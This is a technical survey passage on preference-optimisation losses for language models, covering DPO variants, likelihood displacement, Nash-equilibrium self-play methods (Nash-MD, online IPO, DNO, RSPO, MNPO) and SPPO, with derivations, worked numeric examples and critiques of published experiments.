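$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

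For KL, the slope $f'(t)$ is $\log t+1$. The constant 1s cancel, so the loss is the same as DPO's. Pipano and colleagues work out which other functions $f$ are suitable.

The paper's "DPO-inducing" condition requires the slope of $f$ to go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, if it has a limit there. Removing the last of a response's probability then always makes the objective worse, so the optimal policy leaves every response some probability. The derivation sets the objective's slopes at the two responses equal, which is valid only if both probabilities are above zero. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, but the paper proves that this is unnecessary.

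To be "displacement-resistant", $f$ must have its minimum at $t=1$ or above. The KL function does not qualify because its minimum is at $1/e$ (about 0.37), where its value is negative. This is harmless when the penalty sums over all responses, because probability taken from some responses must go to others and the total can't fall below zero. But the penalty in the objective mentioned earlier covers only the responses in the dataset. Probability can therefore move to responses outside the dataset without adding to the penalty, and lowering the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses reduces it.

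A lemma shows that if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response inside it, the restricted objective leaves each recorded response with at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. The assumption is plausible, since a prompt usually has two recorded responses and an enormous number of unrecorded ones. The probability can also fall much further. If β is 0.1 and the best unrecorded response has a reward 0.2 higher than a recorded one, the recorded response ends at $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of its reference probability.

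The lemma also covers functions with a minimum at exactly 1, and it still implies that no recorded response gains probability under them. Passing the test therefore means that responses are not forced to lose probability, but they may not gain any. Pipano and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not shown to be sufficient.

### DPO with an adaptive beta

Their own choice is $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is not convex but meets both conditions. The loss, SquaredPO, is

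$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{t_w}\,\rho_w-\frac{\beta}{t_l}\,\rho_l\right)$$

This loss is DPO with a separate β for each response, which doubles whenever that response's probability halves. This is meant to regularise a preferred response more strongly when its probability falls, and so counteract the drop.

Differentiating the formula gives a somewhat different result. The next table shows how strongly the loss pushes down the rejected log-probability when β is 0.01, as in the paper's experiments, and the preferred log-ratio is 0.

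| Rejected log-ratio | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| -3 | 0.0049 | 0.28 |
| -5 | 0.0049 | 0.0053 |
| -6 | 0.0049 | about $10^{-9}$ |

SquaredPO at first pushes the rejected response down more than 50 times as hard as DPO does, then stops almost completely a few units below the reference level. It also pushes the preferred response down once that response's log-ratio exceeds 1. These limits are narrow for long responses, so SquaredPO mostly keeps both responses near where they started. But it doesn't protect the preferred response when, for example, the preferred log-ratio is -5 and the rejected one is -6. The rejected term is then so much larger that the loss is close to zero, and the preferred response gets practically no push back up.

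The two example pairs from the earlier sections, both with a gap of 10, show how the four losses differ. As before, β is 0.1 and a plus sign means an upward push. For the gate, the rejected response has a typical token probability of 0.05.

| Loss | Log-ratios +2 and -8 | Log-ratios -5 and -15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.027 / -0.027 | +0.027 / -0.027 |
| DPO-Shift ($f$ = 0.8) | +0.030 / -0.024 | +0.033 / -0.027 |
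| Bounded-DPO (λ = 0.5) | +0.043 / -0.00001 | +0.061 / 0 |
| Gate-DPO (sequence-level) | +0.044 / -0.003 | +0.060 / -0.005 |
| SquaredPO | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

DPO-Shift, Bounded-DPO and Gate-DPO all push harder on the preferred response when its probability has fallen. Ideally, SquaredPO would prevent that fall in the first place.

### Splitting the DPO loss in two

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, also trace the problem to a penalty that covers too few responses, but they get there by taking the loss itself apart. For a single pair with margin $m$, the split is an identity:

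$$-\log\sigma(m)=-\frac{m}{2}+\Big[-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

The term $-m/2$ raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a constant coefficient of β/2. The term in brackets is smallest when $m$ is zero, so it pulls the two implicit rewards together. Its value does not depend on which response was preferred.

Over all possible pairs, the first term scores each response by its average chance of winning minus one half. The bracketed term compares every response with every other, so it reaches its minimum only when the trained model equals the reference model. A real dataset supplies only a few labelled responses, and the bracketed term then depends only on the gaps between them, so it no longer restrains their probabilities from falling together. However, this term needs no preference labels, so developers can also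 apply it to unlabelled responses.

PRO approximately restores the missing comparisons. It treats all unrecorded responses as one giant response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the recorded ones. For long texts, this giant response has nearly all the probability both before and after training, so its log-ratio stays close to zero. Comparing each recorded response with it therefore acts like an anchor term at the reference level. For one pair with β at 0.1 and half the sampling weight on the giant response, the log-ratios would settle at about +5.3 and -5.3, almost the same as Cal-DPO's targets. Because the approximation uses only the total probability of the unrecorded responses, probability can still concentrate on a few of them.

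Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and took each method's best result over several values of β. The pairwise version of PRO reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO. It scored 29.0 on IFEval, compared with 19.2 for DPO.

PRO also accepts single responses labelled good or bad. In one experiment, the researchers discarded 99% of either the good or the bad responses before training Pythia 6.9B on the rest. With few bad responses left, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses stayed between 48% and 51% at every strength of the bracketed term. With few good responses left, the model produced repetitive, meaningless text and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Making the bracketed term seven times as strong raised the win rate to 57.2%. The researchers conclude that unlearning bad responses is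 harder than learning good ones. The result also suggests that the push against bad responses must be limited much more when there are few good responses to learn from.

### What happened to the probabilities

Mouiche and Bahi made the most direct comparison, training Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH for five epochs. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model. The gap is the margin without the factor β.

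| Loss | Gap | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | -11.90 | -26.35 | -27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | -10.60 | -25.40 | -25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | -0.95 | -9.43 | -7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | -6.74 | -3.02 |
| Gate-DPO (sequence-level) | 8.48 | +1.17 | -7.31 | -1.42 |
| Gate-DPO (token-level) | 8.90 | +1.30 | -7.60 | -3.86 |

DPO and DPO-Shift produce the largest margins between the two responses, but DPO also makes the preferred response about 150,000 times less likely. Choosing runs by margin alone would have selected the two worst. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, fine-tuning on both responses before DPO, did not help here either (-12.20 for the preferred response).

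IPO removes most of the fall without a gate, and Cal-DPO comes within 0.3 of the gated results, so the gate accounts for less of the improvement than the table first suggests. The "unrelated text" column also includes shuffled words, which users don't need the model to produce, so it measures how much training changes the model more than how much it harms it.

The poor result for DPO-Shift is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the value of $f$. The gates averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.7 during training, and the token-level gate can't fall below 0.44. A constant factor of about 0.65 would have been the natural control. Without it, one can't tell whether Gate-DPO works because it targets improbable responses or because it weakens the rejected side by about a third.

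The size of the effect is uncertain too. In an appendix experiment with the same model, dataset and stated training budget, the preferred log-probability changes by -4.84 under DPO and +3.50 under the sequence-level gate, instead of -11.90 and +1.17. The direction is consistent, since gating raised the preferred response's probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. In two of them there was little decline to correct, because DPO had barely lowered the probability (-0.06) or had raised it (+1.13) on LLaMA-7B.

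SquaredPO also moved probabilities in the intended direction. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with LoRA for four epochs. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, but only 4.2% did under SquaredPO. With a small Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

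### Did better probabilities give better answers?

The evidence for Gate-DPO comes from a pilot with 30 prompts. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared gated models with their ungated versions, and the gated ones won more than half of the time in all 32 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 32 separate tests would be, because the comparisons reuse the same prompts and both judges rated the same kind of output from just two models, Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B. With 30 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The researchers ran each comparison twice with the same random seeds, so the second run adds little information. Neither end of the reported range, 52.0% to 68.7%, matches a whole number of wins out of 60 (30 prompts, run twice).

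The judges also had to choose the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer, which isn't necessarily the better answer. When asked to describe the sea from the beach, the DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times, and the gated model wrote about photographing a piece of paper and making a 3D model of it. GPT-5.4 chose the DPO answer. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge that both models often fell into loops and attribute this to the small training budget. When both answers are this poor, a preference between them is very weak evidence of how the loss would affect a capable model.

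Bounded-DPO beat DPO on two benchmarks that are scored automatically, without a judge. On IFEval, it scored 27.2 with Qwen2.5 0.5B and 74.3 with the 7B model, leads of 1.9 and 1.6 points. On GSM8K, it scored 30.0, a lead of 2.5 points. These are single runs, like those of the anchored losses it was compared with, and none of the leads is clearly larger than the noise. Bounded-DPO also beat DPO on both benchmarks at every λ tested in *Rethinking DPO*, which is somewhat stronger evidence. In the paper's 100-epoch stress test, it stayed closest to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 177 compared with 240 for DPOP. The model from that test solved $x^2+3=12$ correctly, although its working included a false equation.

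In the SquaredPO evaluation, GPT-4 compared summaries of 512 held-out posts from before and after training. The table also includes χPO, an earlier loss whose function $f$ has its minimum at 0.57, between the minima for DPO and SquaredPO.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO gets much worse with more training, and after four epochs the three losses rank as the theory predicts. But DPO after one epoch has the highest score in the table, and SquaredPO is hardly better than the untrained model at any point. SquaredPO's result fits the calculation above, in which it keeps both responses close to their starting level. After one epoch, DPO and SquaredPO also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6% and 29.2%) and MT-Bench (7.925 and 7.924). The researchers used standard DPO settings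 and did not tune SquaredPO, so a better β might let it learn more. On present evidence, its benefit is protection against training for too long, which developers can also get by stopping early.

### What a weaker push leaves behind

Preference training is meant to make bad outputs rare, and a loss that pushes them down only weakly may fail to do so. In the example with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), the rejected response gains probability once its factor drops below 0.4, because the upward push on the preferred response also raises the rejected one. Mouiche and Bahi give this explanation for their LLaMA-7B runs, where the rejected log-probability changed by -0.88 without the token-level gate and by +0.08 with it. After fine-tuning on both responses, training with the gate raised the rejected log-probability by 2.17.

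The preferred response's probability is not enough to decide how far to weaken the push on the rejected response. In the appendix tests on Pythia-410M, this probability kept rising with the threshold τ, up to the highest value tried. Judged by probability alone, it would be best to remove the push entirely, which leaves something like SFT. But the poem experiments in *3D-Properties* showed that weakening the push too far lowers quality.

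The risk is easiest to see with short answers. For a one-word response, the quantity $s$ in the sequence-level gate is the probability of that word. At the default threshold, the gate halves the push on a harmful one-word answer that the model still gives 10% of the time, and removes over 90% of the push on one that it gives 5% of the time. Bounded-DPO behaves similarly. If training has cut the probability of such an answer from 20% to 2%, the push against it is only 9% as strong as the push towards the preferred one. The gate's default threshold is harmless for long responses, because a typical token probability of 10% means that the model will practically never write the whole text. Mouiche and Bahi leave tests of the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

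## Preference learning as a game between two policies

Most of the losses discussed so far keep DPO's assumption that each response has a fixed reward, which can be inferred from people's choices. No such reward exists when preferences are cyclic, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Several methods therefore score a response by the probability that it is preferred to a response from an opposing policy, which is usually the model itself.

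### Three responses that beat one another

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a short one, a detailed one and a friendly one. The judges form three groups of equal size, with these rankings from best to worst:

- short, detailed, friendly
- detailed, friendly, short
- friendly, short, detailed

Each judge's preferences are consistent, but two thirds of all judges prefer short responses to detailed ones, two thirds prefer detailed responses to friendly ones, and two thirds prefer friendly responses to short ones.

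No set of rewards reproduces these preferences, because the short response would need a higher reward than itself. If a dataset contains equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison. If the dataset has no comparisons between the short and detailed responses, the fit gives the detailed response a reward 1.39 higher than the short one's, although most judges prefer the short one.

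The best reply depends on the opponent. The short response does best against a model that always writes the detailed one, the friendly response does best against the short one, and the detailed response does best against the friendly one. IPO's optimum also depends on the opponent, because its objective maximises the win rate against the fixed policy that produced the data. If that policy always writes the detailed response, the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability and τ is 0.1, the optimum is 82% short, 15% detailed and 3% friendly. A model that always writes the friendly response would beat this optimum 61% of the time.

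A policy that produces each of the three responses a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent. Any other mixture loses more than half of its comparisons against at least one of the three responses.

### The preference game and its penalty

In the preference game, two policies answer the same prompt and a preference model estimates which answer people would prefer. Each policy's payoff is its average probability of winning, which is $P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)$ for the first policy. A Nash equilibrium policy, such as the equal mixture above, is one that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. If one response beats all the others, even by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium policy always produces that response.

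The regularised game adds a KL penalty for each player, which makes the outcome less extreme:

$$P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first player maximises this quantity and the second minimises it. At the equilibrium, both use the same policy $\pi^*$, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\tau}\Big)$$

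This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the response's win rate against $\pi^*$ in place of its reward. Because $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, the equation does not give the solution directly.

Suppose the reference model produces the short, detailed and friendly responses with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With τ at 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.60, 0.17 and 0.22. The friendly response's probability more than doubles because it beats the short response, which the model writes most often. DPO trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons would fit equal rewards to all three responses and leave the reference probabilities unchanged.

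### Multiplicative weights and Nash-MD

The multiplicative-weights update is an old method for playing such games. It raises each response according to its average win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

The constant η sets the step size. The table shows the result of one large step from the probabilities above, with η = 5. The last column shows a step of Nash-MD, which also uses a reference model. In this example, the reference model gives all three responses equal probability.

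| | Start | Win rate at start | After multiplicative weights | After Nash-MD (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 53.3% | 0.685 | 0.525 |
| Detailed | 0.30 | 41.7% | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Friendly | 0.10 | 55.0% | 0.124 | 0.214 |
| Best opponent's win rate | 55.0% | | 58.2% | 54.4% |

After the plain update, the new policy beats the old one 51.3% of the time, but it has moved away from the equal mixture and is easier to beat. More steps do not help, because the current policy keeps circling as each response in turn becomes common and then loses ground to the response that beats it. The average of all the policies along the way does approach the equilibrium. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, call it unrealistic to deploy this average, which would require developers to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer.

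Munos and colleagues introduced Nash-MD in 2023 to make the latest policy itself converge to the regularised equilibrium. Each step has three parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference model, by multiplying $\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}$ by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$ and normalising.
2. Measure each response's win rate against this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probabilities by $\exp(\eta\times\text{win rate})$ and normalise again.

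The reference model affects both the opponent and the starting point of each update. In the table, this influence is enough to move the policy closer to the equal mixture.

In practice, a model can't mix the probabilities of all possible responses, so Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, blend the two models' token scores at each position, which gives a somewhat different distribution. The practical algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, is a form of reinforcement learning. It changes the log-probability of one sampled response in proportion to its win probability minus one half, less τ times its log-ratio. It does not directly change the log-probability of the response it compares against.

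### IPO on the model's own samples

The main result of Calandriello and colleagues links this theory to an ordinary pairwise loss. In online IPO, the current model generates both responses, a preference model labels them, and training applies the usual IPO loss. The optimiser treats the sampling distribution as fixed at each step.

The optimal policy for offline IPO is the best reply, with a KL penalty, to the policy that produced the data. In online IPO, the model produces its own data, so training can converge only to a policy that is the best reply to itself, which is the equilibrium of the regularised game. Even away from this equilibrium, the expected gradient of online IPO equals, up to a constant factor, that of self-play, in which the model learns to beat a frozen copy of itself.

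The proof assumes a finite set of responses, exact averages over all pairs, and a preference model whose probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one. It also implicitly assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. It identifies a point where training can stop but does not show that training reaches that point.

Online sampling also partly protects against likelihood displacement. When the model generates its own pairs, a response that gains probability becomes more likely to appear in later comparisons, where the preference model can reject it. This protection is weaker in practice because each prompt gets only a few samples.

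The equivalence with the game does not extend to online DPO. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO. With only two possible responses, that optimum differs from the game's equilibrium unless the judges are evenly split. If two thirds of judges prefer the first response, the reference model gives both responses equal probability, and the penalty strength is 0.1, the game's equilibrium produces the first response 84% of the time and the RLHF optimum 99.9%. However, for the three-response cycle with equal reference probabilities, the equal mixture is a stationary point of both the game and online DPO, so a cycle alone does not make their solutions differ.

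Calandriello and colleagues also proposed IPO-MD, which samples both responses from a blend of the current and reference models. They compared the methods by training a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news and using a separate model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries. Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons and Nash-MD-PG in 62.1%. The difference between online IPO and IPO-MD was within the variation between seeds.

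They conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the others, but wins against five other trained models do not measure closeness to an equilibrium. Nash-MD-PG has the same stationary point as IPO-MD for the same settings, yet it did no better than online DPO (48.0%). The form of the loss and the tuning therefore probably explain more of the result than the equilibrium.

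### Four later recipes

Later methods differ in the opponent, in how they keep the model near its starting point, and in the loss.

| Method | Opponent | Pull towards earlier models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, practical version | current model, with GPT-4-Turbo's answers added | only towards the model at the start of each round | DPO |
| INPO | current model | towards a weighted mix of the current and reference models | squared, pairwise |
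| RSPO | current model | a penalty of the developer's choice, relative to the reference model | squared, pointwise |
| TD-MNPO | several earlier versions of the model | towards a weighted mix of those versions | pairwise, with a target for the gap |

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) turns the multiplicative-weights update into a loss on pairs. In theory, each pair has a soft label equal to σ of the difference between the two responses' win rates. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, this label lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so the ideal gap between the log-ratios is finite. Exact win rates would take too many comparisons, so in practice Rosset and colleagues keep only pairs with a clear winner and treat the label as certain. The loss then becomes ordinary DPO, with the model from the start of the round as its reference, and the ideal gap becomes infinite.

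"Direct Nash Optimization" trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Orca-2.5, for three rounds. In each round the model wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo scored these and one answer of its own. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training on UltraFeedback prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| none | 10.8% |
| more SFT on preferred answers | 11.6% |
| offline DPO, four epochs | 19.5% |
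| all pairs from DNO's three rounds, in one offline pass | 18.6% |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.6% |

The fourth row is the most informative control because it suggests that collecting pairs from each new version of the model helps more than the content of those pairs. With about ten times as many prompts and six rounds, DNO reached 33.1%. The paper's headline gain of 26 points is measured from a starting win rate of 7% that is not length-controlled; the like-for-like gain is 22 points. GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and the opponent on this benchmark, so the result partly measures how well the model learned GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. After three rounds on UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.

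Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the original reference model in the loss. It resembles online IPO, but measures changes in probability relative to a mix of the reference model and the latest version of the policy.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, argue that pairwise losses such as those of DNO and INPO do not rule out likelihood displacement. Their own loss gives each response a target of its own:

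$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RSPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]^2+\lambda R(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A response should become more likely if it wins more than half of its comparisons against the current model, and less likely if it loses more than half. Without the penalty $R$, the loss is the same as that of SPPO, an earlier self-play method. Tang and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalty $R$ if the penalty is convex enough, the steps are small enough and the samples are on-policy.

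The criticism of pairwise losses in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concerns limited data. The paper proves that a similar loss has a unique solution over all possible pairs, but a few sampled pairs do not determine that solution, as is also the case with offline DPO.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, RSPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.1% to 35.4% in three rounds. Iterative DPO ended at 22.3%, SPPO at 28.5% and offline SimPO at 32.1%. Running SPPO for up to nine rounds raised its best result only to 29.2%. RSPO's lead over SPPO was about 5 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 1.3 points on a small Gemma 2 model. Tang and colleagues tuned RSPO's penalty for each model but ran SPPO with its default settings, so the comparison somewhat favours RSPO.

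Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) replaces the single opponent with several. In the theoretical update, the new policy starts from the geometric mean of its opponents and gives each response more weight the higher its average win rate against them. If all players use the same policy, this average is just the win rate against that policy, so adding players changes how training approaches the equilibrium but not the equilibrium itself. The time-dependent version, TD-MNPO, uses earlier checkpoints as opponents, which mainly reduces sudden changes between rounds.

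Wu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| SimPO | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 |

TD-MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval 2 depends on the judge. In repeated runs, it was 4.8 points with an older GPT-4 model, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini. A third player added 2.9 points, and a fourth added only 0.15. The method also has extra weights for the past versions, and the researchers chose these weights by grid search. They stress that TD-MNPO was the only method in the table to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its 3.3% is one solved problem out of 30.

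### Are cycles common enough to matter?

Wu and colleagues state that human preferences are often circular, citing other work rather than measuring it. Ordinary preference datasets can rarely show whether this is true, because a cycle takes at least three comparisons for the same prompt and most datasets have only one. Judges who are each consistent can produce a cycle when they disagree, as in the example above, but that cycle disappears once any of the three groups makes up more than half of the judges.

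The DNO and TD-MNPO experiments could not have benefited from handling cyclic preferences, because their labels came from giving each response a single score, which cannot produce cycles. DNO used GPT-4-Turbo to score responses on a six-point scale, and TD-MNPO used a reward model. The gains must come from other features, such as fresh samples, repeated rounds and the pull towards earlier models. RSPO is a better test because its preference model, PairRM, compares two responses directly and can produce cycles, but Tang and colleagues do not report how often it did.

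Defenders of the game can reply that it is useful even when preferences contain no cycles. Like IPO, it protects against near-certain preferences. It also adds an opponent that improves with the model, so training doesn't keep rewarding wins over weak old responses.

### What an equilibrium leaves out

A policy can be guaranteed to win half of all comparisons and still not reflect how people's preferences are divided. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the majority's answer, and the other 40% never see the one they prefer. A KL penalty gives the minority's answer some probability, but no single value of τ makes the policy match people's preferences on every prompt. With two responses and equal reference probabilities, the equilibrium matches a 60:40 split only if τ is 0.25 and a 90:10 split only if τ is 0.18. The RLHF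 optimum with β at 1 would match both splits, but only because the reference probabilities are equal.

If every response in some group beats every response outside it, an equilibrium policy of the unpenalised game never produces a response from outside the group. If it did, a policy that moved that probability into the group would beat it in more than half of comparisons. Voting theorists value this property and call the smallest such group the Smith set.

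The penalty removes this guarantee. Suppose the reference model gives 90% probability to an answer that loses 60:40 to the only alternative. With τ at 0.1, the regularised equilibrium still produces the losing answer 77% of the time. Developers may accept this to stay near a trusted model, but a policy that always gave the alternative would beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

Even a policy at the exact equilibrium is optimal only under the preference model, which may not match people's preferences. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, and repeated self-play moves the policy towards responses that it may judge unreliably. Tang and colleagues saw SPPO's win rate fall in later rounds and suspect this is why. RSPO with PairRM performed about as well as SPPO with a preference model of 8 billion parameters, which is consistent with RSPO's penalty compensating for a weak preference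 model. Without such a penalty, a fixed bias in the preference model can shape the result. DNO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew from an average of 1,174 characters to 2,228 in three rounds, and Rosset and colleagues attribute the jump in length after the first round to optimisation towards a spurious signal.

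## Self-play losses and what they do to each response

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which turns the multiplicative-weights update into a loss with a separate target for each response. SPIN, a slightly older self-play method, keeps DPO's loss and changes only where the two responses come from.

### From win rates to targets

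One round of SPPO has four steps:

1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes $K$ responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares these responses with one another. The estimated win rate $\hat P(y)$ is a response's average chance of winning against all $K$, counting a tie with itself.
3. Training moves the log-ratio of each selected response, measured against $\pi_t$, towards a target set by its win rate.
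4. The trained model becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and writes the responses for the next round.

The target comes from taking the logarithm of the multiplicative-weights update:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)-\log Z$$

Here $Z$ is the normalising constant, which cancels in pairwise losses such as DPO and IPO. SPPO replaces $\log Z$ with $\eta/2$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

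This is a pointwise loss, the same as RSPO's without the penalty.

### When $\eta/2$ is a poor estimate

A policy always wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself, so $\log Z$ is close to $\eta/2$ when η is small. It is never lower than $\eta/2$, and the error grows with η and with the spread of the win rates. The earlier cycle of short, detailed and friendly responses, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, shows how large the error can become:

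| Response | Win rate | Exact target, η = 5 | SPPO target, η = 5 | Exact target, η = 1,000 | SPPO target, η = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 53.3% | +0.13 | +0.17 | -14.4 | +33.3 |
| Detailed | 41.7% | -0.45 | -0.42 | -131 | -83.3 |
| Friendly | 55.0% | +0.22 | +0.25 | +2.3 | +50 |

The approximation is good when η is 5. When η is 1,000, the exact update gives practically all the probability to the friendly response. That response's log-ratio can't exceed 2.3, which would raise its probability from 0.10 to 1, so SPPO's target of +50 is impossible to reach. SPPO's target for the short response also has the wrong sign.

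In an appendix, Wu and colleagues work out $\log Z$ for two extreme cases with very many responses. If a fair coin toss decides each comparison, $\log Z$ approaches $\eta/2$. If the responses have a strict ranking and the better one always wins, $\log Z$ approaches $\log\frac{e^\eta-1}{\eta}$. This limit is 0.54 for η = 1 and 993 for η = 1,000. With the larger η, only responses with a win rate above 99.3% should gain probability. Wu and colleagues chose $\eta/2$ partly because they expect human preferences to be inconsistent, and they suggest tuning the constant as an alternative.

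### One gap, three losses

To compare SPPO with DPO and IPO, Wu and colleagues divide the log-ratios by η and call the results $a$ for the preferred response and $b$ for the rejected one. These are the implicit rewards with $\beta=1/\eta$. If the preferred response is certain to win, the losses for one pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(a-b),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=(a-b-1)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2$$

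| $a$ | $b$ | DPO loss | IPO loss | SPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | -1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |
| -4.5 | -5.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 50 |

The gap is 1 in every row, so DPO and IPO treat every row the same. SPPO penalises the last row heavily and pushes both responses back up. Cal-DPO has similar targets and does much the same.

In the IPO loss here, a gap of 1 between $a$ and $b$ means a gap of $1/\beta$ between the log-ratios, which is twice the usual target of $1/(2\tau)$ if τ equals β. The factor of two comes from counting a response's tie with itself. With that tie included, the winner of a pair has a win rate of 3/4 and the loser 1/4, so the win rates differ by 1/2 instead of 1.

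### The value of η in the experiments

Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 and $K$ to 5, and train on only the best and the worst of the five responses. If the best response is certain to beat the other four, its win rate is 0.9 and its target is +400. The worst response then has a target of -400. Less certain comparisons give smaller targets, but even a win rate of 0.6 gives a target of +100.

Language models can't reach such targets. A response that starts with a log-probability of -139, like the earlier 200-token example, can never have a log-ratio above +139. While the log-ratios remain far from their targets, the squared loss acts as a nearly constant push:

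| Log-ratios, preferred and rejected | Push up on preferred | Push down on rejected | Within-pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 800 | 800 | 1 |
| +2 and -8 | 796 | 784 | 1.02 |
| -5 and -15 | 810 | 770 | 1.05 |
| -50 and -100 | 900 | 600 | 1.5 |

The absolute sizes matter little with an optimiser that rescales its steps. The last column matters more, because the strong protection seen at $a=-4.5$ almost vanishes here. With η at 1,000, $a=-4.5$ corresponds to a log-ratio of -4,500. At a log-ratio of -5, the preferred response gets only slightly more support than under DPO, and it would still lose probability in the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1).

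SPPO's push also doesn't fade as the two responses separate. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing DPO's fading pair weight could make models degenerate, so something else must keep SPPO stable, probably its short training. Each round uses about 20,000 prompts, and the next round starts from the model after one epoch. The learning-rate schedule covers 18 epochs, with a warm-up over the first tenth, so the learning rate is still rising at that point.

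Using $\eta/2$ may even help, though it is a poor estimate of $\log Z$. Suppose the five responses are strictly ranked, with win rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Estimating $\log Z$ from these five gives 898, so the target is +1.6 for the best response and -798 for the worst. Nearly all of the initial push would then fall on the rejected response, whereas using $\eta/2$ makes the two pushes equal in size.

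Wu and colleagues defend the constant by comparing it to a baseline in reinforcement learning, a number that developers subtract from rewards to reduce noise. A baseline needn't be exact, because the pushes from a constant cancel on average over random samples from the model. That argument doesn't fully apply when training uses only the best and worst responses, because the constant then sets the balance between them.

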